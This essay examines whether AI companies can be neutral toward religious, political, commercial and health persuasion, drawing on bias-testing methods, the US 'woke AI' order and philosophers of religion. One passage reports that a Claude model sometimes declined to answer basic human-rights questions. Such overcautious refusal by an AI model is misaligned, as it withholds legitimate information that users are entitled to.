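The company could even out the effects by giving the chapel a larger allowance. But it would have to investigate which religions seek converts and how much they rely on letters to do it, and the extra letters would crowd residents' inboxes, which the cap was meant to prevent.

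### Disputes about the baseline

Before the chapel had AI, its volunteers wrote 50 letters a month by hand. A cap of 100 doubles the chapel's reach compared with then, but cuts its letters by 95% compared with unlimited use of AI. The chapel and the company could therefore agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the cap hurts the chapel.

Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. For example, an AI company that refused to write anything for any congregation would help the ones with paid staff to do the writing.

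Neutrality of treatment partly avoids this dispute because nobody has to measure success, but it leaves a smaller dispute about what to count, as the newsletters show. Fisher and colleagues also follow Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Letting the temple send 1,000 letters and the chapel 100 would be less neutral than giving both the same cap, whichever baseline one prefers. So people can still recognize and correct plain favoritism, even though a disputed baseline rules out perfect neutrality.

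### Is a secular answer neutral?

Suppose the widow on the customer's list asks a chatbot how to cope with her husband's death, and it suggests seeing friends, talking to a grief counselor and getting some exercise. A believer might object that this answer, though it says nothing against religion, omits the most important source of comfort and treats life without God as the normal case. American courts accept something like this objection when they count religion as a viewpoint.

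Thomas Nagel made a related complaint about Rawls, who tried to derive principles of justice from a starting point that favored no outlook. Nagel argued that this starting point already assumed an individualistic outlook, in which the best thing anyone can want is to follow his own path without interference. Other critics say that liberal states are biased toward individualistic ways of life. Kymlicka argues that these critics misread liberal theory, though he grants that they raise important questions about culture and community.

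One reply to the believer is that leaving God out of an answer isn't the same as denying God. That reply is more convincing for a question about changing a tire, which people of every faith do the same way, than for one about grief, to which religions offer their own answers.

Patten has a better reply. He concedes that neutrality rests on a non-neutral value, that people should have a fair chance to live by their own convictions. He compares this to a country that stays out of a quarrel between two others because it wants to please a third. The country still treats the two neutrally, even though its reason for doing so is partisan. Charles Larmore wants the justification to be neutral too. According to *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, he accepts that John Stuart Mill's principles are neutral between ways of life but objects that Mill defends them by appeal to individuality,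 a value many people reject.

An AI company probably can't meet Larmore's standard. Anthropic appeals to users' independence to explain why it wants Claude to be even-handed, and people whose religion teaches them to defer to clergy on important questions may not share that value. A company can meet Patten's standard. To meet it, a chatbot answering the widow could mention prayer and a congregation among the things that help some people, or ask whether she is religious. Some atheists might find that irritating, but it would give her the choice.

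### Health claims and what counts as contested

Almost nobody wants an AI model to be neutral between the claim that flu vaccines keep people out of hospital and the claim that vaccines cause autism. Fisher and colleagues warn against "both-sidesism", in which a model presents weak and strong positions as equally credible. They also note that information quality can differ between political viewpoints, so a model that gave every side equal space might have to include more misinformation.

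This is a strong objection to neutrality of effect, but not to viewpoint neutrality in the sense of judging all sides by the same standard. Anthropic's rule against false health information applies equally to both sides of a dispute, so constraining one side more doesn't by itself make it biased, just as the town isn't biased because softball players use the field more often than cricketers.

The company still has to decide which questions the evidence has settled. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus" (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints" exist. Neither phrase specifies who has to agree or who decides that a view is legitimate. If the company went by opinion polls, a well-established fact would count as contested once enough people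 denied it. If it went by expert bodies, it would give authority to institutions that one side distrusts. Rawls had the same difficulty with the word "reasonable", which Fisher and colleagues say he left vague on purpose.

A company can reduce the problem by publishing its test for when a question is settled and trying that test on claims that different sides like. If the test is agreement among 90% of specialists, the company should apply it to claims that embarrass the left as well as the right. This guards against favoritism, though it won't satisfy anyone who thinks specialists are the wrong people to ask.

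Neutrality is hardest to apply to health because one short message can contain a matter of fact, a personal choice and a political demand. A letter might tell a widow that a flu shot lowers her risk of hospitalization, that this is worth a sore arm, and that nursing homes should require the shot for staff. A company has good reason to take a side on the first point and stay neutral on the other two. If it wrongly stays neutral on the fact, someone may become seriously ill within weeks, but if it enforces the current consensus too strictly, it may silence a critic who turns out to be right.

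Political messages also mix facts and values, but in politics the sides are organized and watch how a company treats them. This can tempt the company to aim for the midpoint between two parties, which is still a political position, as Fisher and colleagues point out about moderate views. A midpoint between Democrats and Republicans also leaves out socialists, libertarians and anyone else whose views don't fall between those of the two parties.

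A company rarely has to choose between neutrality and accuracy about central religious doctrines, because there is no agreed test for them and it can decline to judge any of them. But there is no midpoint between religious views that it could adopt as neutral. If a chatbot made the tolerant-sounding claim that all religions are paths to the same God, it would contradict atheists, as well as Christians and Muslims who think their own religion is true in a way the others are not. Even calling faith a personal choice can offend people who consider it a duty.

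### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues conclude that political neutrality in AI is impossible, for the philosophical reasons above and for technical ones. People with opinions write and select the training data. A model's answers also vary from one try to the next, so a model that is balanced on average can still give someone a biased answer. Fisher and colleagues still think developers should approximate neutrality, and they describe eight techniques for doing so. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole AI system, and one to all the systems on the market.

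| Technique | What happens | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | People may not get information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | A bare fact, such as the current school budget, can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out every reasonable view | Answers get long, and weak views can look as good as strong ones |
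| Output transparency | The model takes a side but labels its bias | The answer can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and similar topics alike | It can't adapt to what a person needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leanings | It can entrench the opinions people already have |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's biases | Biased models can influence even people who know about the bias |
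| Neutrality through diversity | People choose among systems with different leanings | Richer groups may find it easier to build one |

Some techniques for achieving neutrality conflict with each other. A socialist and a conservative get the same answer under uniform neutrality but opposite answers under reflective neutrality, so a company that promises neutrality has to specify which kind it means.

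The choice also matters for users who want to persuade others. OpenAI's ban on mass campaigning works like refusal, since it helps no party. A company that helped every campaign argue its own case would be closer to reflective neutrality. Both policies treat parties equally, but they would produce very different elections.

Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques models were using in early 2025. GPT-4o gave several views in 99.3% of its answers to questions asking for a political opinion. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in about 8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious and sometimes avoided questions about basic human rights, which the researchers thought should be answered directly. GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own, and in a small sample its labels matched those of human reviewers 75%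 of the time. The results are therefore more useful as an illustration of the method than as a description of today's models.

### What a paired-prompt test measures

Anthropic tests for political bias by giving a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides. It might ask for an essay in favor of the Democrats' approach to healthcare and then one in favor of the Republicans'. A second model compares the two responses. If one essay has three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the pair gets a low score for even-handedness. The second model also records refusals and checks whether each response acknowledges the other side.

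In November 2025 Anthropic published even-handedness scores for six models, based on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. The scores were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

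Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the 2025 comparison, which included its own answers. Anthropic checked its grades by having other models grade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Since people disagree that often about what is even-handed, a gap of one or two points between models means little. Llama's gap of almost 30 points is harder to dismiss, though the graders also differed most on Llama. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

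A high score means that the model gives both sides similar help with a single request. That help may still be inaccurate, since a model that wrote two equally misleading essays could score well. The essays may also differ in how much they persuade readers, which researchers would have to test on people. Anthropic acknowledges that the test covers mainly American politics and only one reply at a time, so it would miss a chatbot that drifted toward one side over an hour of conversation. The test also gives every topic equal weight, whether or not voters care about it.

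An average can also hide a pattern. Suppose 68 of the 1,350 pairs, about 5%, are uneven. A model that favored the left in 34 of them and the right in the other 34 would be a bit erratic, while one that favored the same side in all 68 would be biased, but both would get the same score.

### OpenAI's measure

OpenAI tests something slightly different. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. One version of the immigration question refers to "racist border militarization", and another claims that the country is "being invaded". A grading model looks for five faults:

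- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's anger or slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

The two tests can give different results. A chatbot that echoed the anger of liberals and conservatives equally might pass Anthropic's comparison, because it treated both sides the same, but it would fail OpenAI's test for amplifying anger.

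OpenAI scored bias from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. Its older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Models stayed close to objective on calm questions but showed more bias on angry ones, and angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

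OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses show signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

### Testing for religious bias

A paired test of religion would need many more pairs than a test of American politics, where a tester can often make do with two sides. Nine religions and atheism make ten positions, or 45 pairs. For each pair, the tester would ask for one letter persuading someone to move from the first position to the second and another for the reverse, which makes 90 letters for a single topic.

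The letters in a pair also shouldn't always match. In some countries, people risk prison or violence for leaving Islam but not for converting to it. A careful model might mention the danger in only one letter, and a simple grader would mark that as bias. Religions that don't seek converts cause another problem, because an accurate letter on their behalf might say that there is no need to join.

*Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), by Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou, tested how GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continued sentences about Muslims. The continuations were violent 66% of the time, more often than for other religious groups. Adding positive adjectives to the prompt lowered that to 20%. GPT-3 is long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current models. The paper also concerns stereotypes, and a model could avoid every stereotype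 about Muslims and still write weaker arguments for Islam than for Christianity.

Such a test should include atheism as well as religions. A model might treat all religions alike but write better arguments for leaving religion than for joining one, or the reverse. A test that compared only religions would not detect this.

### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump made neutrality a condition for selling language models to the US government. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) tells federal agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order doesn't regulate what companies sell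 to the public.

It also has a large exception. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A vendor can qualify for the exception by disclosing, for example, the standing instructions it gives the model. This is close to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency, which discloses bias without removing it.

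In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to request at least four things from AI vendors: a usage policy, technical summaries of the model, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers (Vought 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Agencies may ask for more, including results from tests that use pairs of political prompts. Anthropic had published such a test a month earlier, while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune 2025). Vought's summary of the second principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". The guidance doesn't cover national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

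Agencies have since put the principles into practice in different ways. In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers contract templates and told them compliance was mandatory, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. That month, however, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued a new clause that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause instead requires vendors to make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, but the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

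Critics object mainly to who decides what is neutral. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship by making companies follow each agency's definition. In August 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organizations warned that an undefined standard would let an administration press developers to change their models for political reasons. In an interview for *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that officials could label any content they disliked "ideological". Hickok (2026), by contrast, criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

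The order's justification favors a viewpoint. It calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and counts unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. Americans disagree about how far those concepts describe reality, and the order names no comparable dogma on the right. A model that carefully explained the evidence for systemic racism, along with the criticisms, might make a vendor nervous even though it met the order's standard of truthfulness.

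Some of the order's complaints would still hold under a neutral standard. It describes one model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A paired-prompt test would count that as a failure regardless of the tester's politics. The order's operative wording could also apply to a right-wing dogma, so a fair-minded official could enforce it evenly, but it would do little to stop an official of either party from enforcing it selectively.

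### A neutral model and a neutral rule

All these tests and federal requirements concern how a model answers, not what customers may do with the answers. A company can be neutral in its model's answers but not in its usage policy, or the reverse.

Suppose a company lets each side of a ballot measure use its model to write 10,000 letters. The model writes slightly better letters for the supporters, which win over 3% of readers, or 300 votes, compared with 2%, or 200 votes, for the opponents. That difference could decide a close local election, but nobody would notice the problem from reading the usage policy, because it gives both sides the same permission.

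Conversely, a chatbot could describe the arguments for and against a vaccine mandate with perfect balance while its maker's usage policy allowed only supporters of the mandate to send letters in bulk. That chatbot would get an excellent score on a paired-prompt test.

Anthropic deliberately separates neutral rules from neutral products. Its standards of even-handedness apply to its own platforms, but businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values as long as they follow the usage policy. This rule is neutral because it lets a conservative magazine offer a conservative chatbot and a socialist magazine offer a socialist one, even though neither chatbot is neutral.

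Anthropic also tests whether Claude follows the usage policy's rules on elections, using 300 harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as for campaign content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did 99.8% of the time, which is about one mistake in 600. With so few mistakes, the models could hardly have favored one party when deciding whom to help, at least on requests like these. The test doesn't measure whether the campaign content was equally good for both parties, which is closer to what the paired prompts test.

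The federal order concerns bias in a model's answers, so it doesn't forbid a usage rule like OpenAI's ban on mass campaigning. A government buyer might still be able to override such a rule. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the GSA clause takes precedence over any conflicting terms of service.

For religion, both companies have a neutral rule by default, so a church, a mosque and an atheist society could each ask for 500 letters on the same terms. Someone would have to run the 45 pairs to find out whether they would get equally good letters.

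## What could justify a different rule for religious persuasion?

An AI company could make its rule for religious persuasion stricter or looser than its other rules. It could stop its model from writing tailored letters for missionaries, as OpenAI does for political campaigns, or exempt religious persuasion from rules that apply to other kinds of persuasion. Either change would need a reason that applies more strongly to religion than to politics, commerce and health.

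Many common reasons for a separate rule on religious persuasion also apply to other kinds of persuasion. Lonely people join churches, for example, but they also buy things they don't need from telephone salespeople. If loneliness is the problem, a rule against exploiting lonely people would address it better than a rule about religion, which wouldn't protect them from the salespeople.

### Is religion special?

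Philosophers of law have long debated whether governments should treat religion as special, for instance by exempting believers from laws that everyone else must obey. In *Why Tolerate Religion?* (2008), Leiter accepts that governments have good reasons to tolerate religion, such as respect for conscience, but argues that these reasons also cover people whose consciences are secular. By his test, a reason to single out religion would have to rest on a feature that "all and only" religious beliefs have, or on one that would not justify toleration when other beliefs had it.

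Leiter found two features that together come close to distinguishing religion from other beliefs. Religions make categorical demands, which believers must obey regardless of their own wishes or what they may suffer. They also insulate some beliefs from ordinary standards of evidence. Some devout people who accepted such demands resisted the Nazis and apartheid, while others bombed abortion clinics. Communists resisted the Nazis with equal commitment, but Marx presented his theory as science that evidence could refute. Leiter did not think these two features justified privileging religion. McConnell, a law professor who reviewed Leiter's later book critically, quotes its conclusion that there is "no apparent moral reason why states should carve out special protections" for people who live by such demands.

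In *Religion's Specialized Specialness* (2013), the law professor Andrew Koppelman defended special treatment for religion without claiming that religion has an essence. He argued that religion is an imperfect stand-in for several good things at once, much as a state uses a driving test to license drivers because it can't observe safety directly. He considered freedom of conscience too narrow a replacement, because much religious practice has little to do with duty. When a survey asked Catholics why they went to Mass, 37% mentioned the feeling of communicating with God and only 6% said that the Church required it.

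Christopher Eisgruber and Lawrence Sager, two scholars of constitutional law, argue, in Koppelman's summary, that religion deserves no privilege over other deep concerns but does deserve protection from discrimination, because religious minorities are particularly vulnerable. First Things' *Free to Believe* gives their example of two Muslim police officers whose department bans beards. Eisgruber and Sager would exempt the officers because the department has probably already exempted others for nonreligious reasons. By the same reasoning, an AI company that helps a secular charity write to bereaved people should also help a mosque do so.

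Laborde (2015), in *Religion in the Law*, proposes breaking religion into features and asking which one matters for a given law. She lists seven: religion can be a view of the good life, a moral obligation, part of someone's identity, a way of associating with others, a target of discrimination, an institution that takes over a person's whole life, and a doctrine that outsiders can't assess. If an employer bans headwear, she would exempt a Muslim woman's hijab but not a clown's hat, because the woman's integrity depends on wearing the hijab. She would also consider exemptions for secular commitments that matter as much to people. McConnell objects that no other human activity combines all of religion's roles. Laborde replies that this unique combination doesn't by itself justify special protection.

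Her method suits an AI company best, because a rule on persuasion usually targets one feature. It also lets a company treat religion as special for some purposes and not for others, which Berg, another law professor, points out is not a contradiction. A company could therefore exempt doctrine from a rule about evidence and still be strict about how missionaries pressure people.

### Identity, family and the cost of leaving

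The Canadian philosopher Elmer Thiessen defends proselytizing in *The Ethics of Evangelism*, but he defines conversion as a change in someone's belief, behavior, identity and belonging. Few purchases change all four. A widow who joins a strict church may stop eating with her son, and leaving the church later may not repair their relationship.

Many people do leave demanding groups, though. Thiessen (2006), in *The Problems and Possibilities of Defining Precise Criteria*, cites the sociologist Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church, a movement that critics accused of brainwashing. A third of recruits left of their own accord after four months, and few stayed longer than two years. Another study, which covered several groups, found that two-thirds of the most involved members eventually left. These figures are evidence against the idea that recruits lose the ability to choose. But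 they don't measure what people lost by leaving, because they count someone who got bored the same as someone who left without savings or a marriage.

Not all conversions lead to losses this serious. A Methodist who starts attending the Lutheran church across the street may keep all her friends. Some secular commitments can also be as damaging as joining a strict religion. People who join a revolutionary party can lose their families, and those who join a sales scheme that recruits through relatives can lose their savings as well as those relationships. This argument therefore supports special care with any commitment that is hard to reverse. A model could refuse to help pressure someone into deciding immediately to be baptized, sign over a house or have an operation.

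### Claims about God and the afterlife

A company might control religious messages more closely than messages about meals because nobody can check whether prayer reaches God. But a reader can usually tell that a letter about God makes disputed claims, so it is less likely to deceive her than a letter that invents a clinical trial, which looks like ordinary evidence. A rule against uncheckable claims would also have to cover political claims, such as that liberty matters more than equality, and the atheist's claim that there is no God.

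Promises and threats about an afterlife come closer to being unique to religion. In the plainest case of coercion, the person who makes the threat can carry it out, as a landlord can evict a tenant. A preacher doesn't control hell and, if he is sincere, thinks he is warning people, as a doctor warns a smoker. This is a good reason not to follow the Indian conversion laws that classify such sermons as coercion.

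Still, a reader can't discount the preacher's warning the way she discounts a doctor's. Suppose she has a 1 in 100 chance of a hospital stay that would cost her $5,000. Avoiding that risk is worth about $50 to her, or $25 if she halves the probability because she doubts the warning. If the penalty is endless suffering, even one chance in a million still leaves an unlimited expected loss. Pascal's wager uses this reasoning to argue for believing in God. Leiter makes the related point in a footnote that incentives in another world can give people very powerful reasons to act in this one.

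Few readers calculate like this, and someone who finds the threat absurd will ignore it. Different religions also threaten people with hell for opposite choices, so the calculation has no answer. But for a reader who already half believes, the fear may be strong, and nothing that happens in her lifetime can show that the warning was false. Predictions that a country will collapse or that a vaccine will kill people are frightening too, but people can eventually compare them with what happened.

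A ban on mentioning hell would still be hard to defend. It would keep some religions from presenting a central doctrine without affecting other religions or atheism, which would bring it close to a viewpoint-based rule. A narrower rule could restrict fear tactics, such as a countdown or a new frightening message every night, on any subject.

### Speaking to grief and exploiting it

In *An Evangelical View of Proselytism*, Thiessen and Schirrmacher (2018) discuss a World Council of Churches statement that condemns exploiting people's loneliness, illness or distress to win them from another church. They agree that exploitation is wrong but ask what counts as exploitation. People often change churches because members of another church cared for them, and Thiessen and Schirrmacher see nothing wrong with that care.

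Grief is also one of religion's main subjects. A meal company can sell dinners to a widow without mentioning death, but a church that could not mention death to her would have to leave out much of what it believes. A rule on vulnerability therefore needs to distinguish between addressing someone's grief and exploiting it.

A worry about what evangelicals call friendship evangelism suggests one way to do this. Churchgoers befriend people in the hope of bringing them to church, and the missionary Jacob Loewen feared that the friendship could become mere bait. Thiessen contrasts this with a Christian who argues for her faith to a Jewish colleague. The colleague rejects the argument, and they stay friends. A similar test for the Thursday bereavement group is whether the widow may keep coming if she never joins the church. The test would also apply to a political party's food bank or a supplement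 seller's support group for cancer patients, so it doesn't require a special rule for religion.

### Machines that seem to speak for God

Religious leaders have worried more about AI's spiritual authority than about its use in bulk mail. *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026), a draft paper for the G20 Interfaith Forum, collects views from many traditions. Pope Leo XIV warns against treating AI as an oracle or a friend and has urged priests not to write their sermons with it. The Orthodox theologian Elizabeta Kitanovic describes a tradition that regards giving machines quasi-spiritual authority as modern idolatry. Yaqub Chaudhary, a Muslim scholar, warns that AI could become an object of quasi-worship and defends people's right to refuse it. Mayssoun Olabi, a Muslim journalist, accepts many uses of AI but cautions against relying on it for religious rulings. Some Buddhists,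 however, welcome robot monks.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has unusually detailed rules on AI. According to a May 2026 Deseret News report, its handbook lets members use AI for research, editing and translation, but not as a substitute for the work and spiritual guidance that a talk or blessing requires. The church will not make AI images of God. Gerrit Gong, one of its leaders, said that AI "is not and cannot be God."

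The church also requires its employees to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and to credit AI for content if readers could misunderstand who wrote it. A Latter-day Saint employee who sent the widow a letter written by Claude might have to say so. Anthropic has no such rule for a church's mailings.

Church Law & Tax's *Artificial Intelligence Use in the Church*, a 2026 policy template for American congregations, lets staff use approved tools for emails and social media posts if they check the results and label public AI content. It prohibits deceptive use. The template has no section on evangelism, but it treats prayer requests and details of family crises as sensitive. If the customer's list came from a church's prayer requests, the template would forbid staff to enter it into a tool that lacked written protections for such data.

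A chatbot that tells a widow it is Jesus and wants her to join a particular church is claiming an authority it doesn't have, as it would if it posed as a doctor to sell her pills or as an election official to tell her where to vote. One rule against false authority could cover all three cases. The religious claim is harder to check, because she can look up a doctor's license but no register can confirm that someone speaks for God. The company does know that the model is an AI and holds no office in any religion, and it can have the model say so without deciding whether God could speak through software.

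Richardson describes a proposal by religious groups that models answer questions about a faith from the consensus of its followers and then invite the user to explore other views. This would help a Hindu who is tired of reading outsiders' summaries of Hinduism, but it could also make a chatbot sound like a priest, which other religious leaders in the paper fear. A phrase such as "many Hindus believe" would reduce that risk, although followers of a religion often disagree about what the consensus is.

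### The freedom and the duty to persuade

The first argument for looser rules rests on the right to freedom of religion or belief, which Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects. Many believers understand this right to include spreading their religion as well as practicing it. In 2025 the Article 18 Alliance, a coalition of 38 countries, issued a statement asking technology companies to take human rights seriously when AI affects religion. Only 12 of its members signed, and the United States was not among them.

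This right distinguishes religious persuasion from selling meal subscriptions, but not from political persuasion, since people also have a right to argue about government. The right protects listeners too. A company that took the right to change religion seriously would help a man find arguments for leaving his church as readily as it would help the church persuade him to stay.

Religious duty is a more distinctive reason for a different rule. Many Christians and Muslims consider sharing their faith an obligation, and Laborde thinks people suffer a particular harm when a rule makes them act against what they feel is right. A meal company that has to send fewer emails doesn't suffer that harm. But an animal rights activist or a doctor who has watched children die of measles may feel just as obliged to speak.

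A duty to share one's faith also doesn't clearly include a duty to have AI write 500 letters. A believer who can't use AI for bulk letters is still free to preach and write her own, so the restriction burdens her less than a ban on sharing her faith would.

Another argument for leniency is that companies judge doctrine badly. Leiter describes a similar argument by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who thinks governments should tolerate much harmful speech because officials can't reliably decide which speech to suppress. AI companies' reviewers are no better at knowing which religion or political ideal is right. This argument therefore supports a ban on judging either, but it allows accuracy rules on health, where reviewers can consult evidence. It isn't a reason to allow dishonest conduct in any domain, because a reviewer can recognize an invented testimonial without judging the view it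 promotes.

### What missionaries ask of one another

Many believers who accept a duty to persuade also accept limits on how to do it. The best-known joint code is *Christian Witness in a Multi-Religious World* (2011), which the Vatican's Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue wrote with the World Council of Churches and the World Evangelical Alliance. The churches behind it have about 2 billion members, according to the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.). According to the World Evangelical Alliance's *Christian Witness*, the code responded in part to complaints about unethical missionary methods, which had in some cases led to anti-conversion laws and violence.

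The code calls witness essential for every Christian, but says that Christians who use deception or coercion betray the gospel. It says Christians should not offer money or other incentives as part of their charity, exploit sick people's need for healing, or misrepresent other religions. It calls changing religion "a decisive step" and says converts need enough time to reflect and prepare. It also says conversion is ultimately the work of the Holy Spirit, which gives missionaries a reason not to focus on the number of converts.

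Thiessen goes into more detail. Ministry Today lists his fifteen criteria:

- **Respect for the person:** dignity and care
- **Pressure:** physical coercion, psychological coercion, social coercion and inducement
- **Truth:** rationality, truthfulness and humility
- **Motives:** motivation and results
- **Other communities:** tolerance, identity, cultural sensitivity and the golden rule.

Most of these criteria would apply to a car dealer as well as a missionary. The exception is the criterion against preoccupation with success and church growth, since nobody expects a dealer to be indifferent to sales. Under the golden rule, anyone who claims a right to proselytize must grant it to others. A church that sends 500 tailored letters must therefore accept 500 from the local mosque and 500 from an atheist society, and might reconsider the practice as a result.

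The customer's letters are truthful and involve no coercion, but they could fail to respect the recipient's dignity. Thiessen thinks proselytizing goes wrong when it turns someone into a pawn in an organization's program. A sender who has never met the widow and will not read her letter before it goes out seems close to treating her that way, even if the letter is kind.

Other traditions are warier of missionaries. Thiessen quotes the Jewish philosopher David Novak, who describes proselytizing as "cajoling" people of other faiths to stop being what they have been. But when representatives of several religions met in Italy in 2006, at the start of work on the joint code, they affirmed that everyone has a right to invite others to understand their faith. They added that nobody should exercise this right by denigrating other faiths.

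Margaret Battin, a secular ethicist, ranks methods of seeking converts by how aggressive they are. At the mild end, believers do good works and hope others will follow their example. Uninvited, confrontational appeals fall in the middle, and deception and exploitation at the far end. An unsolicited letter to a widow would probably fall closer to the middle than a chatbot's answer to a man who has asked it about God. The psychologist Michael Langone uses a similar scale for influence in general, from educating and advising people to persuading and coercing them.

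Thiessen objects that both scales treat persuasion as suspect from the start. He thinks trying to persuade someone can show respect, and that indifference is worse. He concedes that his own criteria are vague, since nobody can say exactly how intense pressure must be to become coercion. But he points out that sales programs and political campaigns also plan how to influence people. Anyone who calls a method coercive when a religious group uses it has to explain why it is acceptable in a campaign.

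Partly because of this vagueness, Thiessen prefers voluntary codes and public criticism to laws, which he thinks governments can easily misuse. A usage policy falls between a voluntary code and a law. Misapplying it does less damage than a court's misapplying a law, but a missionary who loses his account over a vague rule has less chance to argue his case than he would in court.

### Who bears the consequences?

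The main reason to treat politics more strictly than religion is that an election binds people who voted the other way or never voted, while a conversion mainly binds the convert. The difference is more about who consents to the consequences than how large they are.

Suppose the 500 letters for the ballot measure change ten votes from no to yes. That moves the margin by 20 votes and has a 1 in 200 chance of deciding the result. The measure would cost taxpayers $800,000 a year, so on average the letters cost them $4,000 a year. Suppose the church's letters win ten converts, who each give the church a tenth of a $40,000 income. Together they give $40,000 a year, ten times as much. But the converts choose to give and can stop, while taxpayers who opposed the measure have to pay.

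Converts' families may not consent, however. When a mother converts, her children may have to change schools, diets and friends. Some religious groups refuse lifesaving medicine for children. Laborde says such refusals can sincerely express a religion's values but that a liberal state need not tolerate them.

Conversions also have political effects. Leiter notes that religious leaders both fought and defended racial segregation in the United States. If a church tells its members how to vote, ten converts may add ten votes for its side at every election, whereas the ballot letters changed ten votes once. Thiessen answers critics who blame evangelism for hatred and disunity by pointing to religious revivals that improved a society's morals. These harms and benefits would both affect people who never converted, so his defense also undermines the idea that conversion is a private matter.

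One difference remains despite these objections. A conversion gives a church no legal power over outsiders, and usually affects them only through further decisions by the convert or by voters. The law can sometimes prevent harm before it occurs, as when a court orders treatment for a sick child. An election result, however, binds everyone by law. This difference justifies more caution about political persuasion than about religious persuasion, but it doesn't justify giving churches more freedom than shops, since most purchases don't bind outsiders either. Concern for outsiders also gives a company reason to watch health persuasion closely where a disease is contagious, because a parent who turns down a measles vaccine puts other people's children at risk.

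### Which grounds support which rule?

| Ground | Religion | Politics | Commerce | Health | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The choice can cost someone her identity or family | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Care with any choice that is hard to reverse |
| Nobody can check the central claims | Usually true | True of values | Rarely true | Rarely true | Accuracy rules for checkable claims, above all in health |
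| Rewards or penalties are endless | In some religions | No | No | No | Possibly a religious rule |
| The audience is grieving, ill or lonely | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | A general rule on vulnerability |
| An AI can claim false authority | As clergy or a deity | As an official | As an expert | As a doctor | A general rule on false authority |
| People have a right to persuade | Strong | Strong | Weaker | Depends on the speaker | Freedom for religion and politics |
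| The sender feels a duty to persuade | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Respect for conscience, religious or not |
| The company is a poor judge | Of doctrine | Of values | Less so | Less so | No rulings on doctrine or political ideals |
| The result binds or endangers others | Indirectly | By law | Rarely | If a disease spreads | Singling out politics and contagious disease |

Only the reason about endless rewards and penalties is unique to religion, and it applies only to some religions. Someone who wants a separate rule for religion could still borrow Koppelman's argument and say that religion combines several risks. Converts can lose a lot, the claims can't be checked, and the audience is often grieving, so a rule might use religion as a proxy for danger, much as licensing rules use a driving test as a proxy for safety.

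Using a request's subject as a stand-in for exploitation makes sense when nobody can detect exploitation directly. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests for religious letters and 4,000 for commercial ones, and 100 of each exploit someone's grief. A ban on religious letters would stop 100 of the 200 exploitative requests and block 900 harmless ones. Suppose the company instead trains its model to recognize exploitation on any subject, and the model catches 70% of exploitative requests while wrongly refusing 2% of harmless ones. The model would then stop 140 exploitative requests and block 96 harmless ones.

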